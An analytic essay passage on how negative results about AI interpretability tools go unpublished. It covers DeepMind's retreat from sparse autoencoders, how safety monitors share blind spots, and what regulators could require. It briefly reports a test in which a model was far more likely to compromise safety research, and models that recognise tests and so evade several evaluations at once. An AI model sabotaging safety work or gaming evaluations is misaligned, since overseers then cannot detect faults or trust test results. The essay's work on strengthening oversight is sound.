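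*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices are common across the industry. It also found that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety inconspicuously, under a reassuring headline. One was in a UK AI Security Institute test, where Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Readers can therefore find negative results about models in these documents, but may have to look elsewhere for negative results about the tools.

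### How Google DeepMind's team changed course

In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In March 2025, the team made that basic research a lower priority, after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful prompts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. They also considered other groups' failures with probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and how few successes had survived comparison with baselines. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. The same inference applies in the lie-detector example, where three passes out of about ten tests count against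 a tool. Making this inference requires a good idea of how many people have tried, which insiders have and other readers usually lack.

Peer review played little part in the decision. Two of the studies that influenced the team, AxBench and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, were still preprints at the time. The team didn't consider its own findings a good fit for a paper and posted them on a forum.

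Other specialists disagreed about what the findings meant. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. Marks was also disappointed by the tasks researchers had chosen, and admitted leaving such views in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages" instead of publishing them.

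By December 2025 the team had moved further, from trying to understand models completely to working on tasks that measure progress towards a specific safety goal (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The failures of SAEs were probably one reason among several. Nanda also pointed to Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

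### Who hears about failures

Gaps in the published record may do little damage if the people who make safety decisions already know which tools fail. DeepMind's change of course is good evidence for this optimistic view. Specialists exchange news of failures long before conferences publish them, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes this knowledge as passing through mentoring and conversation. Large laboratories can also test a tool themselves before they use it.

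These decisions also seldom depend on a single tool. To assess catastrophic risks, Anthropic combines automated evaluations, experiments on how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and testing by outside experts. If three tools each miss 30 per cent of faulty models and their errors are independent, only about 3 per cent of faulty models will get past all three.

However, the errors may have a common cause. A model that recognises tests could pass several evaluations at once. If each of the three tools still misses 30 per cent of faulty models, but 20 per cent of faulty models can evade every tool and the tools' other errors are independent, all three will miss about 20 per cent. Interpretability is attractive partly because it might fail in different cases from behavioural tests. But in the September assessment, Anthropic applied its NLA to transcripts that behavioural monitoring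 had already flagged. Used that way, the NLA could not find a hidden motive in a transcript that monitoring had passed as harmless.

Informal knowledge is also less dependable than a paper. Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed in public, so others could weigh their arguments. A doubt shared only in private messages doesn't get that scrutiny and may be mistaken. It can also be lost when the person who raised it changes jobs.

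A student in a city without an interpretability group may spend months on an approach that others have abandoned without reporting why. Small companies that cannot afford to test a tool have to trust its inventors. AI research assistants may not help either. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that models trained on the literature inherit its omission of failures, and cites evidence that automated summaries can leave out the negative findings that did get published.

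Regulators are perhaps the most important people outside these conversations. Anthropic uses its assessment framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it runs most of the evaluations itself. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), policymakers and the public tend to assume that interpretability is good, while experts dispute its value. A month after DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAEs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay predicting an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

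A regulator could correct for this without joining the specialists' conversations by requiring developers to list the known failures of each tool they rely on and state how many tests of it they ran. In the lie-detector example, the probability that the detector works would be 95 per cent if it passed three out of three tests, but 0.3 per cent if it passed three out of ten.
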